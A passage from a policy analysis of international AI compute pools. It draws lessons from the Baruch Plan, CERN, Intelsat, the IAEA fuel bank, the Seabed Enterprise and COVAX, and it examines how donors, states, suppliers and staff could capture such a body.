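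A pool can make up for its inflexibility if it buys at a discount. Suppose a 30% discount lets it spend $70 on machine time that would cost a team $100. A team that would have rented chips anyway is better off with the machine time, but one that mainly needs transcribers, and values the extra machine time at only $40, would do better with $70 in cash. Indian officials say their bidding produced prices well below those elsewhere, at about ₹140 ($1.50) an hour for an H100. One of them also described the prices as subsidised, so bulk buying may explain only part of the difference.

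Computing time is also easier to control than cash. A pool can stop a dangerous job on its own machines, but a donor who has sent cash may not learn about the job until it has finished. This control matters much more for the cyber tool than for the language model, so one pool could reasonably offer money to some applicants and only machine time to others.

The Takshashila Institution favours vouchers that users could spend with any cloud provider that met common technical standards. In return, users would have to release their models and datasets openly. Vouchers would avoid the need for a separate government portal and let users switch providers if they were badly served. But they wouldn't cover costs other than computing, such as paying a transcriber, and much of the money would go to the largest cloud companies. The openness rule would also need exceptions, since nobody should have to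 publish a tool for hacking hospital computer systems.

Before buying many chips, the body running a new pool could offer each successful applicant either rented machine time or cash worth somewhat less. If most teams in the poorest countries chose the cash, the body should spend less on chips and more on grants.

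## What earlier international holdings of scarce or dangerous resources show

Governments have tried before to hold scarce or dangerous resources jointly. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which a UN authority would have owned the world's dangerous nuclear plants. European states founded CERN to build particle accelerators together, and the United States and its allies founded Intelsat to run communications satellites. The IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. The UN's 1982 law of the sea treaty provided for the International Seabed Authority to have its own mining company, the Enterprise. During the Covid-19 pandemic, COVAX pooled vaccine purchases for rich and poor countries.

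The Baruch Plan was meant to limit a technology, CERN and Intelsat to build one, and the other three to share something that poorer countries might otherwise go without.

| Case | Who paid | Who voted | Where the asset stood | What the strongest state could do alone | Did it keep to its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Nobody, since it never began | An authority, with no veto over punishments | Plants and stockpiles spread across several countries | Keep its bombs if the process broke down | Never tested |
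| CERN (since 1954) | Members, roughly by national income | One vote per member | The Swiss-French border | Leave and take its money with it | Yes |
| Intelsat (1964 to 2001) | Members, roughly by use | Votes by use, with an American majority at first | In orbit, with ground stations in many countries | Block any decision until 1973 | Largely, until its members privatised it |
| IAEA fuel bank (since 2019) | A few donors | The IAEA's board, which set the rules | Kazakhstan | Little, though the host could delay shipments | Yes, but it had no customers by 2024 |
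| The Enterprise (planned in 1982) | Nobody, in the end | The Seabed Authority's members | The deep seabed, outside any country | Stay out and demand new terms | Has never mined |
| COVAX (2020 to 2023) | Donors, and richer members for their own doses | The board of Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Private factories, at first mainly in India | Buy first, or stop exports | Partly, and late |

Three or four of these six bodies did much of what their founders wanted, but that does not mean half of all such bodies succeed. People remember these six because they were unusually ambitious, and another choice of six could give a quite different result. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) are similarly cautious about the Baruch Plan in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. It is a single case, and one large shock might have changed its outcome, so they advise learning more from how people made their decisions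 than from the outcome.

### Owning the dangerous part of atomic energy

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international atomic authority ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima. It would own or manage every nuclear activity dangerous to world security and license the rest (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). It alone could do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought that only the best-informed agency could recognise misuse. The monopoly would also simplify inspection, because any dangerous plant run by someone else would be illegal and inspectors would not have to establish its purpose.

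Baruch saw that a host state might seize the authority's plants, and he estimated that a country that did so could build a bomb within twelve months. He therefore wanted plants and stockpiles spread around the world. The earlier Acheson-Lilienthal Report, on which he based his plan, argued that spreading them would also make joining less risky, because each side would be left with comparable facilities if the authority collapsed.

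The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should take the first risk. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States would keep its bombs until a later stage. If the process stopped after the survey, Washington would have learned a military secret and given up very little. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which the United States, the only country with bombs, would give them up first. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect and only then consider how to enforce the ban, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

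The public argument was mostly about the veto. Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to use it to protect a violator. Several American critics thought this hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war. Under Baruch's draft of December 1946, which Gromyko (1946) sent to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, the system would start only when every state whose participation was necessary had ratified the treaty. The Soviet Union could therefore also block the plan by not ratifying.

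The commission adopted Baruch's principles on December 30, 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote had no effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for years and saw no urgent reason to give up their advantage. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked like a threat to Soviet security. That last problem is the most relevant to AI, because inspectors who check what a country's largest data centres are doing might also learn about its military or intelligence work.

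The planners also counted on being able to supply countries with "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe say such fuel is not technically possible, and Baruch himself warned that the public had overestimated denaturing.

### Building a laboratory and a satellite network

CERN went from a proposal to a ratified treaty in less than five years. The French physicist Louis de Broglie called for a shared European laboratory in December 1949, and the American physicist Isidor Rabi took the idea to UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, in June 1950. Twelve states founded CERN in 1954. The blogger Seifert argues that the United States supported it partly to bring West Germany back into European cooperation and partly to occupy European physicists with research that would not lead to bombs, but calls this account a patchwork of inferences.

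CERN's founding treaty caps each member's required share of the contributions at a quarter. The members pay about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, enough to run two or three of the 64-megawatt pools that $3 billion could build. The treaty also bars work for military purposes and requires CERN to make its results public, and CERN has kept to both rules for seventy years. It still follows its members' foreign policy to some extent, and it ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

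CERN's rules were relatively easy to keep, because an accelerator is little use for attacking a neighbour or dominating a market. Frazier (2024) argues in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* that CERN depended on unusual historical conditions and on the nature of particle physics, and that a similar institute to study the risks of AI would probably not work. He prefers an expert panel that would regularly assess the evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The UN's scientific panel on AI now does roughly this. His doubts apply even more strongly to a laboratory that builds frontier AI, since its members could not safely publish everything it learned.

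Intelsat is a closer precedent for such a laboratory, because satellites had commercial, political and military value. The US Congress voted for a global satellite system in August 1962, and the founders signed interim agreements two years later. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) attributes this speed partly to negotiating outside the UN, where American officials expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and poorer countries to demand one vote per country.

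Intelsat's members had votes in proportion to their expected use of the system. Forethought gives the first American share as 60.1%, but it was probably nearer 61%, because new members could take at most 17% of the votes and Forethought says the American share could never fall below 50.5%. The United States could therefore block any decision. To pass the most important ones, it needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least one European government had to agree. If a dispute about the budget, contracts or launches lasted more than 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5%, which those three countries could supply without Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

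MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI borrows this kind of voting, but the original Intelsat's founders also agreed from the start to renegotiate. The Europeans accepted American control for a few years because they expected their technology to improve and strengthen their bargaining position. New agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%. By 1979 Intelsat had also taken over management of the satellites from COMSAT, an American company.

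Poorer countries probably did better under Intelsat than they would have under the likely alternative, a network owned by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve them. Intelsat also had to charge everyone the same prices, so when competition forced it to lower prices in rich countries, poor countries benefited too. The rich members eventually lost interest and privatised Intelsat in 2001. They had other satellites and undersea cables, and the end of the Cold War gave the United States less reason to win friends through Intelsat.

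### Reserves for countries that might go without

A country that buys fuel for its nuclear reactors depends on its suppliers. If it builds an enrichment plant to avoid this, it also gains a way to make material for bombs. Mohamed ElBaradei, the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), therefore called in 2003 for guaranteed fuel supplies, and about a dozen proposals followed over the next four years, according to the Arms Control Association (2015). The IAEA's own fuel bank did not open until October 2019.

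The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly one full load for a large reactor. Donors gave $150 million, which the IAEA expects to cover the bank's costs for at least 20 years. One charity and one government supplied about two-thirds of the money. JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency, lists $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, $49 million from the United States and €24.4 million from the European Union. Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Kazakhstan gave the rest.

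A country can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply, it cannot get fuel any other way, and it is in good standing with the IAEA's inspectors. It must also pay the full cost of refilling the bank. According to the IAEA, the director general decides whether a request meets these criteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) questioned whether the director general could judge such a case. The IAEA does not know the terms of commercial fuel contracts, and arbitrators can take months or years to decide who broke one.

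Agreement was easier because the bank required so little of anyone. NTI first wanted customers to give up their own fuel plants, but the final rules contain no such condition, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Transparency in the Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*. The IAEA also promises not to distort the commercial market, so fuel companies had little to fear. No country had asked for any of the uranium by August 2024, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). The lack of requests doesn't show whether the reserve has reassured countries that might otherwise have built enrichment plants or whether the market works well enough without it.

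The IAEA owns the uranium stored in Kazakhstan, but Kazakhstan's laws govern its safety and security (IAEA). Because Kazakhstan has no ocean port, the IAEA had to arrange for shipments to cross Russia or China.

The Enterprise was a far more ambitious plan. The 1982 treaty declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. A company that wanted to mine had to survey an area large enough for two mines and let the Authority reserve one, for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Members would lend the Enterprise half the cost of its first mine without interest and guarantee its loans for the rest. Mining companies would have to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair terms.

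The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial countries stayed out. In 1994 governments rewrote this part of the treaty to bring them in. They removed the compulsory sale of technology and the duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine, and they required the Enterprise to begin mining through joint ventures. They also reserved a seat on the Authority's council for the world's largest economy, the United States, which has still not joined. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law, including for areas outside any country's jurisdiction.

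The Enterprise has never run a mine. Some developing countries have taken up the reserved sites with foreign partners. In 2011, for example, the Authority gave exploration rights to a company sponsored by Nauru, a Pacific island state. The Metals Company of Canada now owns that company. The rule reserving sites for poorer countries is still in place, but those countries have had to look elsewhere for the money and machinery to use the sites.

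COVAX, the program for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, had plenty of money by comparison. Gavi, the World Health Organization and the vaccine research fund CEPI set it up in 2020. By June 2021, donors had pledged $9.6 billion for the poorer members, while richer members paid for their own doses. COVAX initially planned to share vaccines in proportion to population until each country could protect about a fifth of its people.

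| Date | Doses promised or delivered |
|---|---|
| Original target for the end of 2021 | 2 billion |
| Forecast in September 2021 for the end of that year | About 1.4 billion |
| Delivered by January 15, 2022 | 1 billion |
| Delivered by the end of 2023, when COVAX closed | Nearly 2 billion |

COVAX delivered about half of its promised doses on time and took two more years to deliver most of the rest. Rich governments had signed their own contracts with manufacturers before COVAX had much money. COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the government held back exports, and the institute did not resume shipments to COVAX until November. Some members with their own contracts, including Britain and Canada, also took doses from the pool that year.

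By 2022 COVAX had gone from having too little vaccine to having more than many health services could use. Gavi, which helped run COVAX, estimates that the programme prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries. Even if Gavi has greatly overestimated its own success, the deaths prevented would justify much of the cost. Late doses still protected people, though many of those who most needed them had already caught the virus.

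### How computing power differs

Low-enriched uranium keeps for decades, so $150 million could pay for the fuel bank and twenty years of storage. Chips have to be replaced, and new racks for the 64-megawatt pool would cost $410 million a year, or about $8.2 billion over twenty years. Intelsat also had to replace its satellites, but it had paying customers, and a free pool would have none. Vaccines expire faster than chips go out of date, but COVAX needed each dose only once.

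AI chips are also harder to inspect than uranium, because the same chip can do almost any kind of work, harmless or dangerous. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and the IAEA's customers may use its uranium only to make reactor fuel, which would need much more enrichment before it could be used in a bomb. A chip that trains a crop-disease model one day can look for flaws in hospital software the next, and an inspector could not see the change from outside. Baruch admitted that the line between dangerous and harmless nuclear work was "not hard and fast", but he hoped a public monopoly would make inspection simpler. A monopoly on AI chips would do that only if governments were prepared to treat every large private data centre as suspicious.

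Private companies already own most of the world's AI chips. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments, by contrast, controlled and paid for early nuclear technology, when its economic value was still unclear. Nobody owned the minerals on the seabed in 1982, and AT&T had not yet built its satellite network when Congress acted. Governments that want a large share of the world's computing power have to buy it from companies, compete with them for new chips or force them to give some up. COVAX is the closest precedent because it also had to buy from companies whose other customers were richer and had ordered sooner.

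Zaidi and Dafoe also note that nuclear weapons add little to a country's security once it can survive an attack and retaliate. A government that has enough warheads can therefore share control of new ones without becoming much less safe. AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful, so no government is likely to feel that it has enough computing power to share control of new supplies.

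The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated than the nuclear trade. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the controlled goods used in both civilian and military nuclear work, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. That makes new chips easier to track but gives a public buyer fewer suppliers to choose from.

Host states have more to gain from seizing computers than from seizing these earlier holdings. Kazakhstan would get little from taking the one reactor's worth of fuel it hosts, because it is already the world's largest uranium producer. A country that seized CERN's accelerators would still need CERN's physicists. Baruch thought a government that seized a nuclear plant would need up to a year to make a bomb. A government that seized a data centre could use the chips within days, and could also use the AI models on them if it got past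 the encryption. A host can also cut off the electricity without sending anyone into the building. Intelsat's satellites were out of reach in orbit, but the United States was the only founding member with rockets that could launch them.

### Which lessons carry over

The clearest warning for a compute pool comes from COVAX, which lost vaccine supplies when India kept doses for use at home, even though COVAX had a contract and $9.6 billion in pledges. The United States could likewise hold back chips in a crisis, and a pool could find it harder to replace NVIDIA than COVAX did to replace one vaccine factory. A small pool could reduce the risk by keeping its machines in several countries and taking delivery before promising users access.

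The Enterprise and the fuel bank suggest that founders should collect money before they give an institution ambitious duties. A treaty gave the Enterprise reserved sites and a right to financing, but governments removed the financing before it had opened an office. The fuel bank had modest aims, but its donors paid two decades of its costs in advance. A compute pool that followed this lesson would start with a few years of fully funded machine time, because twenty years of chips would cost far more than any donor is likely to pay at once.

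Leaving out rivals helped CERN and Intelsat begin quickly, and it would probably help a joint laboratory too. It would not help an agreement to limit AI, because the excluded country could keep developing it. Such an agreement would also face the Baruch Plan's problem of who takes the first risk. MIRI's draft treaty partly avoids this problem by giving all members the same deadline. But the United States has far more chips to declare, and China would have to reveal how many it has and what they can do. Each side could fear that the other would learn what it wanted and then leave the agreement.

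Intelsat's history partly supports the idea that a dominant country will share control if it gets something in return. The United States accepted a smaller vote after 1973 because it already had what it most wanted, a global system built to its preferred design. This probably would not work for AGI. If the project succeeded, the leading country's advantage might be growing when the terms were renegotiated, whereas in the 1960s everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Allies would be safer if the first agreement fixed the date and size of the cut in the leading country's vote instead of leaving them to later talks.

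CERN's seventy years of good conduct suggest that an international research centre could share ordinary computing time responsibly, but they are little evidence that a laboratory could do the same with frontier models that its members could use against one another. An untouched reserve like the nuclear fuel bank would not work for AI chips, because they would lose most of their value while stored for an emergency.

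A British-led proposal from the same period might transfer better to computing power than the fuel bank. The governments of supplier countries would promise not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts, rather than store uranium. The American government could make a similar promise about cloud services for foreign hospitals and universities, at almost no cost and without moving any chips. The value of the promise would depend on the government's willingness to keep it in a crisis. Someone would also have to decide whether a customer had lost service for political reasons or for breaking its contract. The Carnegie Endowment doubted that the IAEA's director general could make that kind of judgement.

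## Would the body stay independent of states, donors and suppliers?

People would have reason to influence a committee that allocates computing time, or an official who judges whether a hospital lost its cloud service for political reasons. Governments, donors, staff and contractors have all steered international bodies in the past. Researchers have measured the influence of governments best, because records of aid and loans go back decades.

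### What a Security Council seat is worth

The Security Council's ten temporary members serve for two years and cannot run for immediate re-election, so a poor country's vote gains value on a known date and loses it two years later. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used this to look for signs of vote buying. They compared the aid each developing country received while on the Council with what it received in other years. Their data cover American aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN aid from 1960 to 2001.

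| Extra aid to a developing country on the Council | From the United States | From UN agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Average year | 59%, or about $16 million | 8%, or about $1 million |
| Years when the Council was most in the news | About 170%, or $45 million | 53%, or $8 million |

American aid to a country rose in the year it was elected to the UN Security Council, stayed high during its term and then fell back. This pattern makes it unlikely that donors had simply become more aware of the country's needs. Countries also campaign for seats years in advance, so they could not have timed their terms to coincide with a major war.

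The 8% figure is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect, and the 59% figure passes only a fairly loose statistical test. The figures for busy years are firmer. Of the five largest UN aid agencies, only UNICEF, the children's fund, showed a clear increase, of 63% in busy years. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American, so American influence is a natural explanation. But with five agencies tested, there was roughly a 23% chance that at least one would show a clear increase by chance. The United States may also have been directing its own contributions to UNICEF rather than other countries' money.

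The World Bank's lending shows a similar pattern. *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) studied 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that temporary Council members received more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. *International Politics and the Subnational Allocation of World Bank Development Projects* found little evidence that a Council seat also changed which parts of a country got the projects.

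None of this proves that anyone changed a vote. *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) came closer, using 36,550 votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions between 1946 and 2015. It found that only the temporary members that voted with the United States received extra money. Friendly countries got it directly from Washington, while less friendly ones got it through the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. In 1979, for example, Bangladesh was on the Council and was voting against the United States more often in the General Assembly. American aid fell that year, but the IMF's loan commitments to Bangladesh rose from nothing to $85 million. A government that agreed with Washington anyway could have received the same money, so even this evidence does not settle whether the money changed votes.

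The researchers think American voters would object to open payments to an unfriendly government but pay little attention to what the IMF does. The United States could use a compute pool in the same way. Suppose it wants the vote of a country that Congress dislikes. An American official could ask the pool's managers to move that country's university up the list before the steering committee meets. The university would then get its machines without the favor appearing in any American budget.

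Smaller donors do this too, though less often. Nigeria finances a fund at the African Development Bank. Anyiam-Osigwe (2025), in *Does African Aid Buy UN Security Council Seats?*, concludes from interviews that Nigeria rarely uses the fund for its own ends. But while Nigeria is on the Council, its West African neighbours, whose support it needs to win a seat, get easier access to loans.

Outsiders would struggle to find such favours in a pool's statistics. A pool that served 92 countries for five years would produce 460 records, one per country per year. About 6% of Kuziemko and Werker's records came from Council members, and the same share would give the pool about 28. Kuziemko and Werker had around 240 such records in their UN data and still could not estimate an effect of 8% precisely. The pool could make favours much easier to spot by publishing the reviewers' ranking next to the final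 awards, so that anyone could see who had moved up.

### How a minority of votes can be enough

*The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone, 2008) examines how the United States used its influence in the IMF, where it had only 17% of the votes. The IMF attaches conditions to its loans, such as limits on government borrowing. Stone sorted the conditions for 96 countries between 1992 and 2002 into 19 categories and counted how many categories applied to each country.

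Countries that received a lot of American aid faced fewer types of condition on their IMF loans, but only if they badly needed the loan. Among vulnerable countries with capable governments, a large increase in American aid (one standard deviation) was associated with a third fewer types of condition. Vulnerability made no difference for countries that received no American aid. Stone interprets this to mean that a government in trouble asks the United States for help, and the United States then puts pressure on the IMF.

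The IMF's procedures make it easier for the United States to influence its decisions. The board almost always decides unanimously, so the bargaining happens before it meets. Staff keep the negotiating papers from the board, which should protect staff from pressure, but the American director routinely interviewed the leaders of missions to Latin America before and after their trips. The United States also has more diplomats than any other country, and the IMF's headquarters are in Washington. Other members tolerate American influence because it keeps the United States committed to the IMF and because they expect the United States to intervene only occasionally.

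Founders of a compute pool might have good reasons to choose consensus and confidential reviews, but these rules could still favor whichever member has the most staff following the pool's work. That member would have more influence than its voting share suggests. In MacAskill's coalition, the United States would have 52% of the votes, three times the share it had in the IMF, before counting informal influence.

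In Stone's account, IMF staff had wide freedom in ordinary years, but the United States stepped in when something it cared about was at stake. This is fairly reassuring for a pool that serves universities, since few of its decisions would interest the US government. It is much less reassuring for a frontier laboratory, because even after ten years without interference, the government could still step in when the laboratory trained a model with obvious military value.

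Stone also expects weaker states to give an international body little authority when they foresee a lasting conflict with stronger states. The World Trade Organization, for instance, can judge disputes under existing rules but cannot write new rules. The same reasoning suggests that governments would be more willing to let an independent staff control shared university computers than frontier AI.

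### Suppliers

A company can influence an international body without a seat in it. In *Lobbying for Conditionality*, Park and Stone matched American lobbying records with the conditions on IMF loans. IMF programmes contained more conditions about finance and labour markets when financial firms lobbied narrowly on banking issues, and fewer when the same firms lobbied more broadly. This is a correlation, and firms may lobby hardest during banking crises, when the IMF would impose more financial conditions anyway. Still, the finding fits poorly with Stone's earlier assumption that firms had little reason to get involved because the IMF's ordinary policies already suited them.

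NVIDIA could do the same by asking American officials to license chips for a public pool only if the pool also used approved American networking equipment and software. By complying with the law, the pool's managers would have to place their next order with the same supplier. McNeil's worry about dependence on donated computing time would apply even if the pool had paid for everything. The warning signs would appear in public lobbying disclosures and in tenders whose specifications only one company could meet.

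The companies that already own most of the world's chips would gain the most from influencing a compute reserve. At each six-monthly review, they could argue that newer firms had inadequate safety measures and should wait. Some of those arguments would be correct, which would make the self-interested ones harder to recognise. If the reserve published its reasons for refusing a buyer, outsiders could at least check whether it held established companies to the same standard.

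### Bodies that resisted

Kuziemko and Werker note that the United States reportedly promised "rich rewards" to temporary members of the Security Council before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It still could not gather enough support, and the resolution authorising the invasion never came to a vote.

The United States also put pressure on the heads of two weapons inspectorates in those years, with different results. In 2002 it led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear weapons programme. The United States opposed a third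 term for him in 2005, but found few allies and gave up. Both men had fixed terms, but that did not protect Bustani. ElBaradei kept his post because other governments were prepared to back him.

The independence of the Security Council and the IAEA did not stop the invasion of Iraq. Stone's *Controlling Institutions* describes a dilemma for any organisation that depends on a very powerful member. If it opposes that member, as the Security Council did over Iraq, the member may work around it. If it gives way too often, as Stone thinks the IMF did, it loses the trust of everyone else. The dilemma would be sharper for a compute pool, which would depend on American export licences in a way the Security Council does not.

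### Donors who choose what their money buys

Donors can openly steer an organisation by earmarking their contributions, which means specifying what the money is for. According to the United Nations' *Key Messages from the 2025 Report on Funding* (2025), its development agencies and programmes received $45.6 billion in 2023. Only 18.8% was core funding, which an organisation can spend on anything within its mandate. Donors had earmarked the rest, some of it for a broad theme and some for a single project. Across all UN system spending, three dollars in every five were earmarked, according to the UN MPTF Office's *Navigating Unprecedented Times*.

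The UN's shift to earmarked funding began with a technical decision in 1967, when the UN Development Programme lifted its ban on such contributions. In *Money and multilateralism*, Graham argues that reliance on restricted voluntary money has since produced "an increasingly bilateral United Nations", in which donors deal with agencies one by one and member states decide less together. In *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, Graham expects the conflict between this arrangement and the UN's egalitarian ideals to persist for some time.

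If a $3 billion compute pool had the same mix of funding, its allocation committee would freely control about 18,000 of its 95,000 H100-equivalents, or fewer than 200 for each of 92 countries. Donors would have a say over the other 77,000. Without bribing anyone or overruling a reviewer, one donor might reserve its share for cyber defence and another for countries where its companies do business.

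Earmarking also seems to make projects work less well. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) compares 7,571 projects that the World Bank, three regional development banks and a UN fund for farming approved between 1990 and 2020. The organisations' own evaluators rated the organisations' performance lower on earmarked projects than on similar projects with core funding. Earmarked World Bank projects also cost more to supervise. The paper attributes these problems to paperwork, because staff who write separate reports for each donor have less time to fix problems on the ground.

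Their comparison allows for differences between countries, sectors and years, but donors may still earmark money for projects that would have been difficult anyway. The comparison also leaves out the main UN agencies. At a June 2026 discussion summarised by the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (2026), which studies UN financing, Angela Heucher also cited evidence that earmarking weakens recipient countries' control over their own projects. *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?* (Reinsberg and Siauwijaya, 2024) cites a 2017 study by Ranjit Lall in which organisations performed better if they had real autonomy, based on expertise and on alliances with groups outside government. A pool might build such alliances with universities and scientific societies that would complain publicly if a donor interfered.

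Donors have a legitimate reason to earmark money, because parliaments want to know what it achieved. Heinzel and colleagues point out that earmarked money has mostly added to core funding rather than replaced it. A computing pool that refused earmarked money might be more independent but much smaller.

Refusing money is especially hard now. Funding for the UN's development work fell 9.8% to $40.2 billion in 2024, according to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Hendra (2026) warns in *Cut to the Quick* that the cuts are eroding the UN's capacity to do its job. Donors who stay also gain influence. If five donors each pay a fifth of a pool's costs and two leave, the other three each pay a third of a smaller budget, and the managers can't do without any of them.

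Donors can also gain influence through elections. Uzonyi (2025), in *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council*, finds that states that give more aid are more likely to win election to the Council. If the pool's members elected its steering committee, a government that had donated machine time might win a seat with votes from countries that had used it. Earmarks and elections are at least visible. If the pool published its donor agreements, outsiders could add up how much of its time each donor had reserved.

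### Staff, contractors and cheap machine time

The Oil-for-Food Programme is the UN's best-known case of large-scale corruption. Between 1996 and 2003 it let Iraq, which was under sanctions, sell about $64 billion of oil and spend the proceeds on food, medicine and other civilian goods. An independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the American central bank, reported in 2005 that Saddam Hussein's government had collected about $1.8 billion in illicit payments. Oil buyers had paid around $230 million in surcharges, and companies selling goods to Iraq had paid most of the rest in kickbacks. More than 2,000 companies had taken part.

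The Security Council had made this possible by letting Iraq choose its own buyers and suppliers. The official oil price was often a little below the market price, so a buyer could pay Iraq a secret surcharge and still make a profit. Iraq made far more by smuggling oil outside the programme, and Council members knew about some of the smuggling. The inquiry also found that the UN official in charge of the programme had corruptly benefited from oil sales, which he denied. Yet the programme achieved much of its purpose, and the inquiry credited it with improving nutrition and health in Iraq.

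Free machine time would tempt people to resell it, as cheap oil does. At the Indian price of about $1.50 an hour for an H100, a year's time on a 95,000-chip pool would be worth around $1.2 billion. If each government nominated its own country's users, an official could nominate a firm with no real project, and the firm could resell its time and share the proceeds with the official. If this happened with 2% of the pool, it would divert about $25 million a year.

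Economists detected that Iraqi oil was underpriced by comparing its price with those of similar oils. Outsiders could similarly look for resold machine time by watching for sellers charging too little to cover the cost of chips. The pool's operators could also check whether the jobs on their machines resembled the approved projects. The simplest precaution would be to let teams apply directly, so that no ministry controlled the list.

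Staff can also misuse money that the organisation has earned. UNOPS, a UN agency that manages building and purchasing projects for others, had accumulated large reserves from its fees. It committed roughly $60 million from these reserves to loans and investments in companies connected with one British businessman, mainly to build cheap housing in poorer countries. Journalists reported in 2022 that the houses did not exist and that much of the money was at risk. The head of UNOPS resigned that May, and the UN later dismissed the deputy who had run the scheme.

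A pool that sold spare computing time to companies could build up reserves in the same way. Its director might then trade computing time for shares in start-ups to help pay for new chips, and end up favouring a friend's firm. Returning surplus income to the members would remove that temptation, but it would also leave the pool more dependent on donors when chips needed replacing.

Honest staff can take an organisation away from its purpose too. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued in 1999 that international organisations behave like other bureaucracies. Their staff come to value the rules more than the results, or allow an exception once and gradually treat it as normal. At the UN's refugee agency, they described officials becoming more willing to send people home in conditions the agency would once have considered too dangerous. In later work, which Stone cites, they add that organisations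 often respond to failure by widening their task.

Stone's IMF data give only limited support to fears of an organisation out of control. If staff had wanted as much power as possible, they would have imposed the most conditions on the most desperate borrowers, and they did not. But an organisation can drift in the way Barnett and Finnemore describe even if its staff do not seek power. India's subsidised chips sat idle for lack of users, and officials responded with plans to help suppliers sell time abroad. If the managers of an international pool were judged by how busy the machines were, they might start renting to companies for a few quiet months and find after five years that companies were their main customers. Outsiders could track this if the pool reported each year what share of its computing time had gone to the users it was founded to serve.

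### Governments that turn a neutral service on their opponents

Interpol passes police requests between 196 countries. One type of request, the red notice, asks police everywhere to find a person and hold them for possible extradition, although each country decides what legal force to give it. Interpol's constitution forbids political activity, but governments have obtained notices against critics and exiles by accusing them of fraud, terrorism or other ordinary crimes.

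In November 2018 Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer living in Australia, on an Interpol red notice that Bahrain had requested. Australia had recognised him as a refugee from Bahrain, so the notice broke Interpol's rules. Interpol cancelled it within days, but he spent more than two months in detention.

Interpol had already made reforms by then. Since 2015 its policy has been to refuse a country's request for a notice against a refugee who fled that country. It created a team of lawyers and police to review requests, and in 2017 it made the decisions of its complaints commission binding. It has also refused repeated Russian requests to pursue Bill Browder, a financier who campaigns for sanctions on Russian officials. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it stopped Moscow from sending alerts to other members before headquarters had checked them.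 These measures have probably stopped many abusive requests, but it is hard to say how many still get through, because Interpol doesn't make most red notices public. A government that fails with one accusation can also try another.

A compute pool would need a way for members to report dangerous users, which a government could easily abuse. Suppose exiles are training a speech model in a minority language, and their former government accuses them of financing terrorism. Cautious staff might suspend the team while they investigate. If the team's award lasted four months and the investigation took three, the government would have largely stopped the project even if the staff cleared everyone. The pool could reduce this risk by requiring evidence before suspending anyone, except in emergencies, and by restoring lost time. It could also publish how many complaints each government made and how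 many proved unfounded.

The pool's records would be another target, because they would show who was training what and on which data. A security service could place an employee on the staff or put pressure on a citizen who already worked there. A senior post at an international body offers limited protection. In 2018 China detained Meng Hongwei, who was both Interpol's president and a Chinese vice-minister, during a visit home. Interpol announced his resignation and elected a successor.

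### Compared with a company or a single government

The companies and governments that would otherwise hold the machines also come under pressure.

| Holder | Who could steer it | A likely first step | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| International pool | Its strongest member, largest donors, main supplier or staff | An earmarked gift, or a private request before a committee meets | Other members, and rejected applicants if the pool publishes its rankings |
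| Company | Its founders, large shareholders, biggest customers or home government | A change on the board, or an official order | Employees, shareholders and rivals, though most contracts are secret |
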